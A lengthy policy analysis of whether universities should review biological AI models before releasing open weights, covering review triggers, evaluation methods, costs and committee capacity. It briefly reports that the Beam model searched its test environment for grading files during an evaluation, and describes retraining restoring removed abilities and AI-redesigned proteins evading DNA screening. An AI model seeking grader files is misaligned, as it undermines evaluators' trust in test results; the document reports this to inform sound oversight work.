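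The National Academies found that AI biological tools couldn't design a virus, but researchers have since used AI to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The National Academies' reasons for doubting that the tools could design a human pandemic virus have held up better. One was the shortage of data linking a virus's genes to its behavior. Scientists had deposited more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but had measured traits such as immune evasion for only a small fraction of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can now generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones.

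The sceptics were right that the early studies didn't show an immediate threat, and no newer study shows that a novice could make a dangerous virus with today's AI. But a trial of mid-2025 chatbots shouldn't much reassure a university deciding on a release now, particularly if its model is a specialized biological one.

### Publishing somewhere else

Even a well-founded refusal achieves little if the researchers can release the model another way. A professor could release it through a company, a student could upload it from a personal account, and a partner abroad could post it from a university that doesn't require review. Many teams already have partners abroad. Of the 865 biological models for which Epoch AI had data on the organizations involved, 249 (29%) were international collaborations, and the true share is probably higher.

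Governments also have difficulty limiting the risks of open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. A campus committee has fewer chokepoints than a government does.

It is hard to predict how many researchers would go around a committee, since so few have faced one. Most of them probably wouldn't, because they want the university's name on the paper, often need its computers, and could lose their jobs or their next grants if they ignored a refusal. It would be harder to deter a team that believes its committee is wrong and has a foreign partner who can publish legally. A funder could reduce this problem in the projects it pays for by applying its conditions to every partner.

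Required review can also make a release less safe if it leads students to release models outside the university. A student who uploads a model from a personal account may skip the tests the lab would have run, and the university loses the chance to suggest a safer version.

### Voluntary norms

Most alternatives to required review still involve precautions. Developers can test their own models, leave dangerous data out of training, widen access in stages, and sign commitments like the ones from 2024 that the Evo 2 team cited. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, proposes tiered access to abilities such as designing DNA fragments and running laboratory robots, with the most sensitive reserved for accredited researchers. Developers would try to suppress the ability to evade checks on DNA orders for all users.

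Moonshot's decision to weaken its model's hacking skills shows that developers do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, but this is rare among biological models. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in its database and a documented safeguard for 3.2%. Frontier language models made up more than half of both groups. Safeguards existed for 95% of the frontier models in the database, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Staged access is also uncommon, since developers offered only 3.8% of the models solely through a hosted interface.

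These figures probably make researchers look more careless than they are. Epoch AI relied mostly on AI to extract the information from published papers, so it would have missed any precaution that nobody wrote down. Many of the models may have been too harmless to need an assessment. The figures also don't show whether the scientists who signed the 2024 commitments kept them, because Epoch AI counted models, not signatories.

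Voluntary checks have become normal at a few large companies with safety staff and reputations to protect, but not in the university labs that make most biological models. Universities could narrow this gap without giving a committee a veto, by requiring teams to publish a short risk assessment with the weights of any biological model. This would meet most of the objections about academic freedom and take a harmless project perhaps an afternoon, but it would not stop a team that had misjudged the danger from releasing its model.

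## Can the models that need review be defined in advance?

Even a short risk assessment for every biological model requires someone to decide which models count as biological. A rule that could stop a release needs a more precise definition, because researchers should know before they start a project whether the rule covers it. Biosafety, dual-use and ethics rules each define what they cover, but those definitions cover little of an AI release.

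### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose a laboratory at a state university trains a genome language model, which learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next word. State money pays the staff, and a federal life sciences grant pays for the computing. The training data are genomes from public databases, including the genomes of viruses that infect people. The lab does no experiments and plans to publish the weights with its paper.

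| System | What triggers a review | Applied to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee (IBC) | Making or handling recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, or organisms containing it | No review. The lab has sequences on a disk and no molecules |
| 2024 policy | A listed agent or a pathogen with pandemic potential, plus a listed outcome | No required review. The policy only encouraged universities to review models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents |
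| 2026 policy | For a first evaluation, any life sciences research at a university with federal life sciences money. For further review, work with a biological agent | The lead scientist must evaluate the project, but it needs no further review |
| Ethics review board (IRB) | Contact with living people, or use of their identifiable private information | No review. The genomes are public and identify no patients |

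Only the 2026 policy requires anyone to look at the project, and that review ends with the lead scientist's attestation. The new federal review body could pick the attestation for a random audit, but it would find nothing wrong. Neither the review nor the audit requires anyone to assess what the model can do.

Some small changes to the project would bring in other reviewers. If the lab put DNA designed by the model into bacteria, the IBC would have to consider that experiment, but not the model's weights. If the lab trained the model on the genomes of identifiable patients, the IRB would review the privacy risks. But if the lab added measurements of which mutations help influenza spread, the answers in the table would stay the same, even though a biosecurity specialist would probably worry about that change more than the others.

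### Lists of agents and outcomes

Lists are the easiest kind of trigger for review to apply. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy* presents Category 1 of the 2024 policy as two lists, one of agents and one of experimental outcomes. Checking a project against both takes minutes, and two scientists will usually get the same answer.

A list still requires judgment, but it lets experts make that judgment once for everybody. The U.S. Government left several Risk Group 3 organisms off the 2024 list, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. The 2025 pause on risky research had no such list and reportedly stopped a good deal of tuberculosis work.

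A university could adapt an agent list to AI by applying it to training data, so that any model trained on Ebola genomes, for example, would need review. This rule would be easy to check but would often select the wrong models. A model trained on a few Ebola genomes among trillions of letters of DNA may learn very little about Ebola, while one trained on related viruses instead could learn a lot that applies to Ebola.

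People can also add data that a model's developers left out. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a genome model whose academic developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Within a few weeks of its release, other scientists had fine-tuned it on those viruses. A rule based only on the original training data would have cleared the original model and might never have applied to the scientists who fine-tuned it.

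Pannu and colleagues would keep agent lists for controlling access to organisms, but not for deciding which models to test. A list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and it can give people a false sense of security about everything it leaves out.

A list of outcomes, such as "increases transmissibility", covers new viruses as well as known ones. But these outcomes are changes in organisms, and a model doesn't change an organism unless someone acts on its output. To apply the list to models, a reviewer therefore has to translate each outcome into something a model can do.

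### The amount of computing

For a little over a year, the United States had a reporting trigger that required no biological judgment. An October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The threshold for general models was a thousand times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

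A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of letters or words the model trains on, and then by six. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 22 times the threshold. If the university lab's model has one billion weights and trains on one trillion letters, it needs 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 6% of the threshold.

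Training compute is an easy and objective trigger for review, but a poor measure of danger. Evo 2 was well over the threshold and would have been flagged, although its developers had removed the most worrying viruses from its training data and found that it handled them badly. EVEScape is a much smaller model and would not have been flagged, but it predicts which mutations will help a virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers want that information, and an attacker might too.

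The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) warned that the potentially most harmful biological models might be small ones with a particularly worrying ability. It still recommended the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold as one of three triggers, alongside sensitive training data and a developer's own claim that the model has a dangerous ability. It also recommended that the government revise the threshold regularly, because better chips and algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing.

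A team could also stay well under the threshold by fine-tuning a large public model to give it a new and dangerous ability, unless the rule counted the computing that others had already used to train it.

### Capabilities of concern

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, the 2025 journal version of an earlier paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes a review trigger based on what a model can do. It matches the outcomes that the 2024 policy listed for experiments with AI model abilities, such as designing a change that would produce one of those outcomes. It calls these abilities "capabilities of concern" and presents them as examples, not a complete list.

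The paper leaves the design of specific tests to governments and developers. The last column below shows the kind of evidence that existing methods could provide.

| Outcome | Matching ability in a model | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier spread | Predicting or designing changes that help a pathogen spread while keeping it viable | Predictions that agree with existing laboratory measurements the model hasn't seen |
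| Greater virulence | Predicting or designing changes that make disease worse, or make a harmless microbe harmful | The same comparison, or a test of its designs in a harmless stand-in |
| Greater toxicity | Designing toxic molecules or proteins | Accurate toxicity scores for known compounds |
| Stability or dispersal | Predicting survival in the environment, or an outbreak's course from a genome | Agreement with published measurements and past outbreaks |
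| New hosts | Predicting or designing changes that let an animal pathogen infect people | Correct hosts for known viruses held back from training |
| Evading detection | Designing sequences that keep their function but look unfamiliar to screening software | Redesigned versions of harmless proteins that the software misses |
| Resistance to treatment | Predicting or designing changes that defeat a drug | A correct ranking of known resistance mutations |
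| Escaping immunity | Predicting or designing changes that defeat a vaccine or earlier infection | Forecasts from old data that match variants seen later |
| More susceptible hosts | Designing agents or toxins that affect particular groups more | Mostly the project's stated purpose and data, since a direct test would be hard to do safely |
| Recreating a pandemic pathogen | Guiding a person or a robot through the laboratory work, or helping to get round controls on materials | Answers to questions written by experts, or supervised trials with a harmless equivalent |

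Pannu and colleagues would test first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a virus can keep spreading, while a toxin harms only the people it reaches. They found that developers had fully achieved and validated only one of the paper's example abilities, predicting or designing viruses that escape immunity. That assessment dates from May 2025, before the AI-designed bacteriophages, and the examples covered only some of what a model might do.

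The paper's approach can work without the 2024 policy. The 2024 version of the paper used an older list of seven outcomes, and the seven in the 2026 policy are almost the same. A university could list the matching model abilities beside the current federal definitions with very little rewriting.

A tester can often reuse a measurement that the developers have already made. In some experiments, biologists change a protein one position at a time and record how well each altered version works. ProteinGym, a public collection, contains 217 datasets from such experiments, some on viral proteins. If a model's scores match the measurements for viral proteins, it has learned something about which mutations those viruses can tolerate. The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, used this method to compare a version with worrying viral proteins in its training data to a version without them. The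 Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reports that the second version did worse on viral proteins but about as well on others.

Developers usually advertise the ability they were aiming for, so their own paper will often provide the first evidence of it. Evading detection is an exception, because few legitimate projects have a reason to measure it. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which AI-redesigned proteins got past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The suppliers could update the software to catch them. The redesigned proteins also didn't work well enough in the laboratory, so a test of the software alone would have exaggerated the danger.

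A list of abilities also needs a threshold for how well a model must perform, because almost any protein model will predict the effects of viral mutations a little better than chance. Pannu and colleagues want experts to agree on thresholds in advance and tie each one to a precaution, but they don't propose the numbers. Until somebody does, each committee will have to decide for itself how much ability counts as a "capability of concern."

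Two models can also pass review separately but be dangerous together. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems and biological tools may together create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. A chatbot that can operate the university lab's genome model might give a novice abilities that neither model would show when tested alone. Triggers applied to one model at a time will not reliably detect this risk.

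Hanke and colleagues would review a model before training if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data from the upper tiers of a system like the one biosecurity researchers have proposed. Hanke and colleagues expect this to cover only a small share of biological models.

The first condition works well for a model built for a specific purpose. A team that seeks funding to predict immune escape should assume it will succeed. The condition works less well for the university lab's general genome model, whose abilities nobody can predict with confidence. The data condition helps with such a model, because the lab knows which files it plans to use.

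These two conditions seem the best of the available triggers for biological models. But Pannu, Hanke and several of their co-authors work at the same Johns Hopkins center that wrote the 2024 response, so the agreement among these papers is less independent than it looks. Hanke and colleagues do cite a similar classification by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization. No university has yet reported how often two reviewers using these conditions agree.

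### What biosafety staff found unclear

For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), Gillum, Knight and Vogel asked the people who would have had to apply the 2024 policy whether they could tell what it covered. They held a workshop at the University of Nevada, Reno, on 10 and 11 October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, committee chairs, compliance staff and laboratory scientists from universities, medical research institutes and federal laboratories.

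The organizers invited participants through professional networks, aiming for a mix of jobs, regions and types of institution. They randomly assigned people to small groups, which held 16 discussions over the two days, and everyone met together for two more sessions. The first day covered dual-use research of concern and the second covered enhanced pathogens. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity.

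The recordings produced more than 200,000 words of transcript. The researchers read the transcripts closely, noted recurring problems, and turned their notes into a set of categories. They then used NVivo software to sort all the transcripts into those categories, which they adjusted as new themes appeared. This method lets the topics come from the participants, but it doesn't show how many of the 45 held each view.

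Most participants seemed to support the policy's aims but had much more trouble with its wording. One asked "how on earth are you defining 'directly'?", referring to research that somebody could directly misapply. Others were unsure how to interpret "highly transmissible", "likely" and "pandemic". One wanted the government to state high, medium or low confidence, as intelligence agencies do.

Participants were also unsure what would happen once the policy covered a project. It required a risk mitigation plan, but they couldn't tell whether that meant changing the organism, restricting the paper or abandoning the experiment. They didn't know who would inspect their laboratories or whether they would have to reopen hundreds of approved projects. They asked for real cases that had prompted the policy and a phone number to call with questions.

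Some of the criticism was unfair. One participant demanded a definition of "reasonably", although the policy defines "reasonably anticipated". Another feared having to review every change to the hosts of *E. coli* on campus, although Category 1 covered only listed agents, which didn't include ordinary *E. coli*. If experienced people misread the policy with the text in front of them, a busy computer scientist filling in a form about a model would probably misread a similar one.

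The complaint about missing guidance was well founded. In late March 2025, six weeks before the policy was due to take effect, groups representing microbiologists, biosafety staff and research universities told NIH that promised details about the paperwork still hadn't arrived and that they didn't know whom to ask, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM, ABSA and COGR Request Clarification on DURC/PEPP Policy* (2025). *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* finds that ambiguity was already present in the series of policies that followed the bird flu papers of 2012.

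Clearer drafting would fix only part of the problem. One participant described a "weird stalemate situation" in which people need the guidance of a list, but with a strict list "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". A vague test avoids that mistake but leaves each university to guess how far the rule extends. Another participant worried both about missing a dangerous pathogen and about a committee member who would see one everywhere.

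Gillum and colleagues recorded what people expected before anyone had applied the policy, so the study can't show that universities would have reached different decisions. Testing that would require giving several committees the same project to review. Still, a university drafting a rule for AI models would benefit from trying the text on its own biosafety staff first.

### From lists to a risk test

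The U.S. Government calls the 2026 policy a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. This is only partly true. The list of agents has gone, but a list of seven outcomes remains, so a reviewer now has three things to decide:

- whether the project uses a biological agent, which no longer has to be on a list
- whether it could produce one of the seven outcomes
- whether the result could seriously harm society, for instance through public health, farming or the economy

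A disease-causing strain of *E. coli*, for example, now counts as a biological agent, and changing its host range is a listed outcome. Routine work with such a strain stays out of the federal process only because of the third question, which requires the most judgment. The fear at the workshop was misplaced under the 2024 policy but would be more reasonable now.

For the second question, relevant experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, and one they consider highly unlikely doesn't count. The new risk test reuses the 2024 policy's "reasonably anticipated" standard, which the workshop participants had already found hard to apply.

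To apply this standard, a reviewer has to estimate a probability, guess whether other experts would share the estimate, and compare it with a threshold that has no number. Suppose two virologists agree that an experiment has a 2% chance of making a virus spread more easily. One could call that highly unlikely and the other non-trivial, and the policy wouldn't show who was right. The third question, whether serious harm "could" follow, is even less precise.

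The standard would be harder to apply to a model, because it isn't obvious which event should have the non-trivial likelihood: the model gaining the ability, somebody using it to design a pathogen, or the pathogen then causing an outbreak. Reviewers can reasonably judge the first from the project's aims and data, but they have almost no evidence about the other two. A rule for models should therefore be based on how likely the model is to gain the ability, and policymakers should judge the chance of an attack.

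A university could also combine lists with some discretion. One list would name the models that always need review, such as those meant to predict how mutations change the spread of a human virus. Another would name common kinds that never do, and both would include worked examples. A reviewer could require review of a model on neither list, but would have to give reasons, and the university would use those cases to update the lists each year. This would confine the arguments to fewer projects, though it wouldn't end the stalemate.

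### How many models a screen would flag

Any criteria a university sets for review will flag some harmless models and miss some hazardous ones. The calculation below uses assumed numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for AI releases.

Suppose universities publish 1,000 models, 5 of them hazardous. Suppose also that the screen catches 80% of the hazardous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

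- Hazardous models flagged: 80% of 5 = 4
- Harmless models flagged: 5% of 995 = about 50
- Total flagged: about 54
- Hazardous models missed: 1

Only about one in 13 flagged models is hazardous, even though the screen is fairly accurate. Harmless models far outnumber hazardous ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

A flag from this screen would therefore justify a closer look at a model, but not a refusal to release it. The university could clear about 946 models quickly and have its experts review the other 54. About 1 in 950 of the cleared models would be hazardous, compared with 1 in 200 before screening. However, the one hazardous model that was cleared could not be recalled after its release.

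The balance depends on what triggers review, so the next table compares the same screen under a strict list and under a vague test, again using invented error rates.

| Screen | Hazardous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Total flagged | Hazardous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 5% | 54 | 1 |
| Strict list | 40% | 1% | 12 | 3 |
| Vague test, cautious reviewers | 95% | 20% | 204 | Usually none |

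A vague federal-style test would naturally make scientists cautious, since they can lose funding for failing to recognize dangerous research but not for flagging too much. If a full review took a week of expert time, the vague test would require about four years of work for every 1,000 models screened. The strict list would require about three months but would miss most of the hazardous models. A university could reasonably accept more false alarms for models that might help start a pandemic than for models with milder risks.

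To replace the assumed numbers, researchers would first need to know how many releases are hazardous. They could draw a random sample from a database such as Epoch AI's and have an expert panel assess each model, using test results where they exist. The study that found high misuse potential in 23% of biological tools doesn't provide this figure, because it covered the highest-performing tools rather than everything universities release.

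They would then have to run the screen on models the panel had already judged, without telling the screeners the panel's verdicts. A random sample would contain too few hazardous models. If a screen caught four out of five hazardous models, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The test would need dozens of known or realistic hazardous examples, mixed in with many more harmless ones.

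Reviewers' disagreements would also have to be counted. Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two people review each case independently, and keeping an anonymous registry of decisions to show where reviewers disagree. But a registry can't reveal hazardous models that the screen missed, because nobody reviews the models it clears. Finding them requires an audit. In the original example, checking a random quarter of the cleared models would mean about 237 extra reviews for a one-in-four chance of finding the hazardous one.

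## Would reviewers have the skills, tests and time?

Screening picks out the models that need a closer look. Someone then has to find out what each one can do and how much its release would help a person who wanted to cause harm. This takes a few days and a few hundred dollars for some models, but others require skills that very few campus committees have.

### What a review has to establish

A competent review of model weights has to answer four questions, which call for different people and equipment.

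| Question | Skills | Computing power | Sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do for someone who prompts it well? | An engineer who can get the best out of a model, and a specialist who can judge its answers | Small for most university models | Test questions, which lose their value if they leak into training data |
| What could it do after further training? | People with experience of training models, and a specialist in the hazard | Up to millions of dollars for a large language model | The extra training data and the altered copy of the model |
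| Would its safeguards last once the weights are public? | Much the same people | Depends on how determined an attacker the reviewers assume | A record of what defeated the safeguards |
| What would it add for a malicious user? | Experimental design, statistics and knowledge of existing models | Little, but a lot of staff time | The participants' work and the marking scheme |

Most teams that can train a model can answer the first question, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The second is harder, and developers often skip it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of recent open-weight models estimated the danger from how often the models refused unsafe requests, although an attacker can retrain them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for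 testing the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the weights.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such tests before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, and trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared the copy with three leading open-weight models and o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The copy did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and slightly better than the open models on some. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

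The team didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. A university using this method would also have to make a more dangerous version of its own model and then keep it secure. Few labs could match OpenAI's budget, although smaller models cost less to retrain.

Even a well-funded evaluation can't prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". A committee can still hope to find evidence of danger and to compare a model with existing ones.

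### Testing a language model

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection gave its open-weight language model Beam and 12 other open-weight models the same set of biology tests, running each test three times. Some tests covered laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Others gave the models software tools and a task with several steps. Another checked whether the models refused dangerous requests and still answered harmless ones.

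Beam scored 61% on practical questions about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models tested. The reference score for human experts was 31%, and even the weakest model scored 48.3%, so a committee that blocked the release of any model that outscored experts would have blocked all 13. The test is still useful for comparing models. Beam also refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests, the second-best result, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

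A committee that receives only a table of scores can miss what a model did during a test. During one of the multi-step tasks, Beam searched its test environment for files that might show how it would be graded. It found nothing useful, and Reflection learned about the searches only by examining records of the model's work.

Reflection then gave 20 people with no science background five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Scientists had already reconstructed this virus. Ten participants could use only Beam and ten could use only Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

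The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and the Kimi average would have been about 1 without one user who scored 56. Reflection rated Beam's added biological risk as "Limited", its term for no material change compared with similar open-weight models.

The rating seems reasonable for a comparison with Kimi, given the other test results, but the trial adds little. Reflection also concluded from it that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial couldn't measure that because no group worked without AI. Almost everyone scored zero on the task, so it couldn't distinguish the two models very well either. If the version of Beam in the trial refused some requests, the low scores may also partly reflect safeguards that somebody could later remove.

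Small trials are common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier ones with 8, 10 and 30 participants. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 participants, turned out to have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. The organizers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, but only around 6% of each group did.

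The choice of test can also change the answer. Novices gained far more from AI in Zhang's computer-based study than in the laboratory, though the models were from about the same period. In that study, the AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. So a trial with beginners may underestimate what a practiced user could do, and reviewers shouldn't assume that a reassuring result is an upper limit.

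### Testing a biological model

Question-and-answer tests don't work on a model that outputs DNA. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found very few public risk tests for biological models of any kind. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built three such tests and tried them on a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters.

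One test used about 10 million sequences from viruses that infect people to measure how well the model predicted their genetic letters. Another compared the model's scores for mutations with laboratory measurements from 16 experiments on human viruses. The last used 369 records to test whether information in the model could predict how deadly different flu strains are to mice.

The mutation test compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, a protein model from Meta whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. The match between a model's scores and the measurements can range from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical rankings). Evo 2 averaged 0.034, and ESM-2 did clearly better. On this evidence, leaving out the viruses had worked, but Wei and colleagues also found that further training could restore some of the abilities Evo 2's developers had removed.

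A committee that tested only the released version would therefore have been too confident in Evo 2's main safeguard. But none of the three tests shows whether a model can design a working virus, so a high score would justify examining the model more closely before refusing its release.

Tests like these need no volunteers or laboratory, and much of the data is public. Their main requirement is probably time from people who understand both viruses and machine learning.

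### What testing costs

Running an existing test is cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives estimates at April 2025 prices. A set of graduate-level science questions cost 57 cents to run on an open-weight Llama model and $81 on GPT-4.5, then an expensive OpenAI model. A set of harder, multi-step tasks cost between $9 and $1,265, depending on the model. A university testing its own model would usually pay close to the bottom of these ranges.

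The total cost of testing grows with the number of tests, repeat runs and comparison models. Reflection's design uses 13 models and runs each test three times per model, which makes 39 runs of each test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of testing has stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. It warns that this cost can strain small academic groups.

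Creating a new test costs far more. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions, cost about $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, a larger set on biology research, cost $2.9 million. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR sees the shortage of skilled staff, particularly people who can organize a large study, as a bigger obstacle than money.

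Universities have two reasons to share testing. A single university could afford to run existing tests but not to invent its own for every unusual model. Most of a trial's cost is also fixed, so adding one more model is fairly easy once the participants are there.

### Who sits on the committees

None of the three kinds of campus committee has to include anyone who can train or test an AI model. The 2026 policy requires an institutional review entity (IRE) to have at least five members with enough life science expertise to review potential DGOF research. It encourages universities to add people from the local community and the biosafety committee (IBC). An IBC must include experts in genetic engineering. An ethics board (IRB) needs only one scientist, who could be a psychologist.

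Each committee could do part of the review. IRE members could judge whether a model that predicts immune escape would matter outside the lab. An IBC could supervise laboratory tests of a model's designs in a harmless stand-in. IRB members regularly read trial designs and would probably have noticed that the Beam trial had no group without AI. None of the committees is equipped to assess how further training could change a model.

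Committees don't have to run the tests themselves. An IRB doesn't run the drug trials it approves, but its members need to know enough to judge the researchers' evidence and notice what is missing. For a model review, one machine learning researcher and one biologist who could explain their fields to each other might be enough in most cases. This makes the shortage look less serious, but the developers would still be testing their own model, so someone independent should at least repeat a few of the tests.

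Many universities might struggle to find even those two people. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, warned in its comments on the planned changes that led to the 2024 dual-use policy that expertise varied widely between institutions. Some had whole departments that knew about pathogens and risk assessment, while at others a single person oversaw all the research. It also noted that institutions got no specific funding for this work, and that a heavier workload could make outside volunteers harder to find.

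MITRE wrote only about biology. Adding AI would widen the differences, because a college with a strong computer science department may have nobody who knows much about dangerous viruses. There seems to be little survey evidence on how IBCs and IRBs handle AI projects, perhaps because few of these projects reach them.

Reviewers would also need to keep some test results confidential. Under the 2026 policy, universities are to protect sensitive information that IRE members see, for instance with non-disclosure agreements. But an IBC has to post its minutes online. If the minutes listed the dangerous tasks a model did well, they would show people who might misuse the model what it can do, so the detailed results would have to go in a separate report.

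### When a review could happen

Biosafety and dual-use reviews begin with a proposal and continue through the work. An AI project's proposal can describe the training data and purpose, but developers learn what the model can do only after training it.

Virus experiments can produce surprises as well. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist whose federally funded work unexpectedly looks like DGOF research must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar rule would be easier to follow for a model, because a finished file on a secure server does no harm while people decide what to do with it. The natural time for a second review is therefore between training and release.

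Many IBCs and IRBs meet about once a month, so a project that needs full committee review can easily wait several weeks. AI companies would find this very slow. According to METR, they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial. Universities are usually in less of a hurry, and peer review of a scientific paper often takes months. For most academic models, a wait of three or four weeks would be tolerable, especially if harmless ones didn't have to wait for a meeting.

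No release could wait for a new laboratory trial, which needs an IRB's approval before it can start. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for the models that come out in between. METR limits this proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, which rules out open weights.

Universities could still use the results of these trials. If a trial found that a strong public model gave novices little help, a weaker academic language model probably wouldn't give them much either. This reasoning doesn't apply to a biological model that is the best of its kind.

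### A large university's caseload

Nobody publishes a count of model releases by university. Hugging Face hosts millions of models but lists them by account, and students often upload from personal accounts. Many of the models are also slightly different versions of the same one. A rough estimate is still possible.

Epoch AI's count of biological models implies roughly 600 releases a year, if it covers about two years. If universities made 80% of them and one large university accounts for 2% of the university total, that university would release about 10 biological models a year. The true number could be higher, because the database won't include every small model.

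Suppose the same university has 100 research groups that train or fine-tune models of any kind, and each publishes three a year, for a total of 300. The table is based on half an hour to check each model on paper and a week of expert time for each full review. It uses the error rates from the earlier screening example, with one hazardous model in every 200.

| Rule | Models a year | Full reviews | Expert time |
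|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every biological model | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Paper check of all models, 5% false alarms | 300 | About 16 | About 20 weeks |
| Paper check of all models, 20% false alarms | 300 | About 61 | About 65 weeks |

One full-time expert could handle either of the first two workloads, but the third would need more than one. A volunteer committee that meets monthly would struggle with any of the three unless the university paid staff to do the checks. The estimate for all models is mostly guesswork, and a university could replace it by asking its departments to record their releases for a year.

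Only one or two of the 300 models would be hazardous, so the review committee would get little practice with serious cases, like Germany's campus committees.

### Consultants, shared services and standard tests

The quickest remedy is to bring in a consultant, who could read the developers' test report and suggest what to ask. Federal rules already let an IRB invite outside experts, although they can't vote. This would work well for an occasional difficult model, but some of the few qualified people will be competitors or collaborators of the team. Consultants would also need computers and time to test how retraining changes a model. A shared help desk, which MITRE suggested for biology reviewers, could replace many of these consultations, since committees at different universities would often have the same questions.

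A shared evaluation service would go further by running the tests itself, and experienced evaluators can work quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly produced a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

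They managed this because they already had staff and tests. However, the assessment covered only hacking, and Kimi K3 was prominent enough to deserve the attention of two governments. A service for universities would need its own staff and a way to decide which models to test first. Shared panels would face the same problem. The service could run the tests and leave the decision to the panel.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a standard set of tests that the government or another outside body could offer for biological models. Reviewers would first read about each model to decide whether to test it. If every developer used the same tests, committees could compare a new model with earlier ones and wouldn't have to judge a different homemade test each time.

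The center acknowledged that it would be difficult to build automated tests for so many kinds of biological model. Some standard tests have become too easy for language models, as the pathogen questions in the Beam report show, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. Standard tests would still help a committee with little expertise more than anything else available, provided it treated a pass as one piece of evidence. For the riskiest models, somebody would also need to test a retrained copy.

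### Reviewing at planning and again before release

A risky project should have two reviews, one during planning and one after training, because the training data are easiest to change at the start and the model's abilities are clear only at the end. For the state university lab that wants to train a genome model on public data, including viruses that infect people, the committee would use the planning review to ask whether the model needs those viruses. If it does, the lab and the committee would agree on the tests, the existing models to compare it with, and the results that would lead to restricted access. The lab could then include the cost of testing in its grant application.

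It's important to settle the thresholds early, because by the end of training the lab will have spent its money and may have a paper ready to submit. The committee will then be under pressure to find a reason to approve the release. A threshold is harder to dispute if everyone accepted it a year earlier.

Before release, the lab would run the agreed tests and an outside evaluator would repeat some of them, including on a retrained copy. If the results were below the thresholds, one or two committee members could approve the release in a few days. Otherwise the full committee would meet. The lab can start testing before the final version is ready. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and Reflection used a pre-launch version of Beam in its trial.

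Requiring both reviews for every model would be wasteful. A short form at the planning stage could pick out the projects that need both. But a general model might look harmless on the form and turn out to have a dangerous ability, so its developers should also have to report any surprising test results before they publish.

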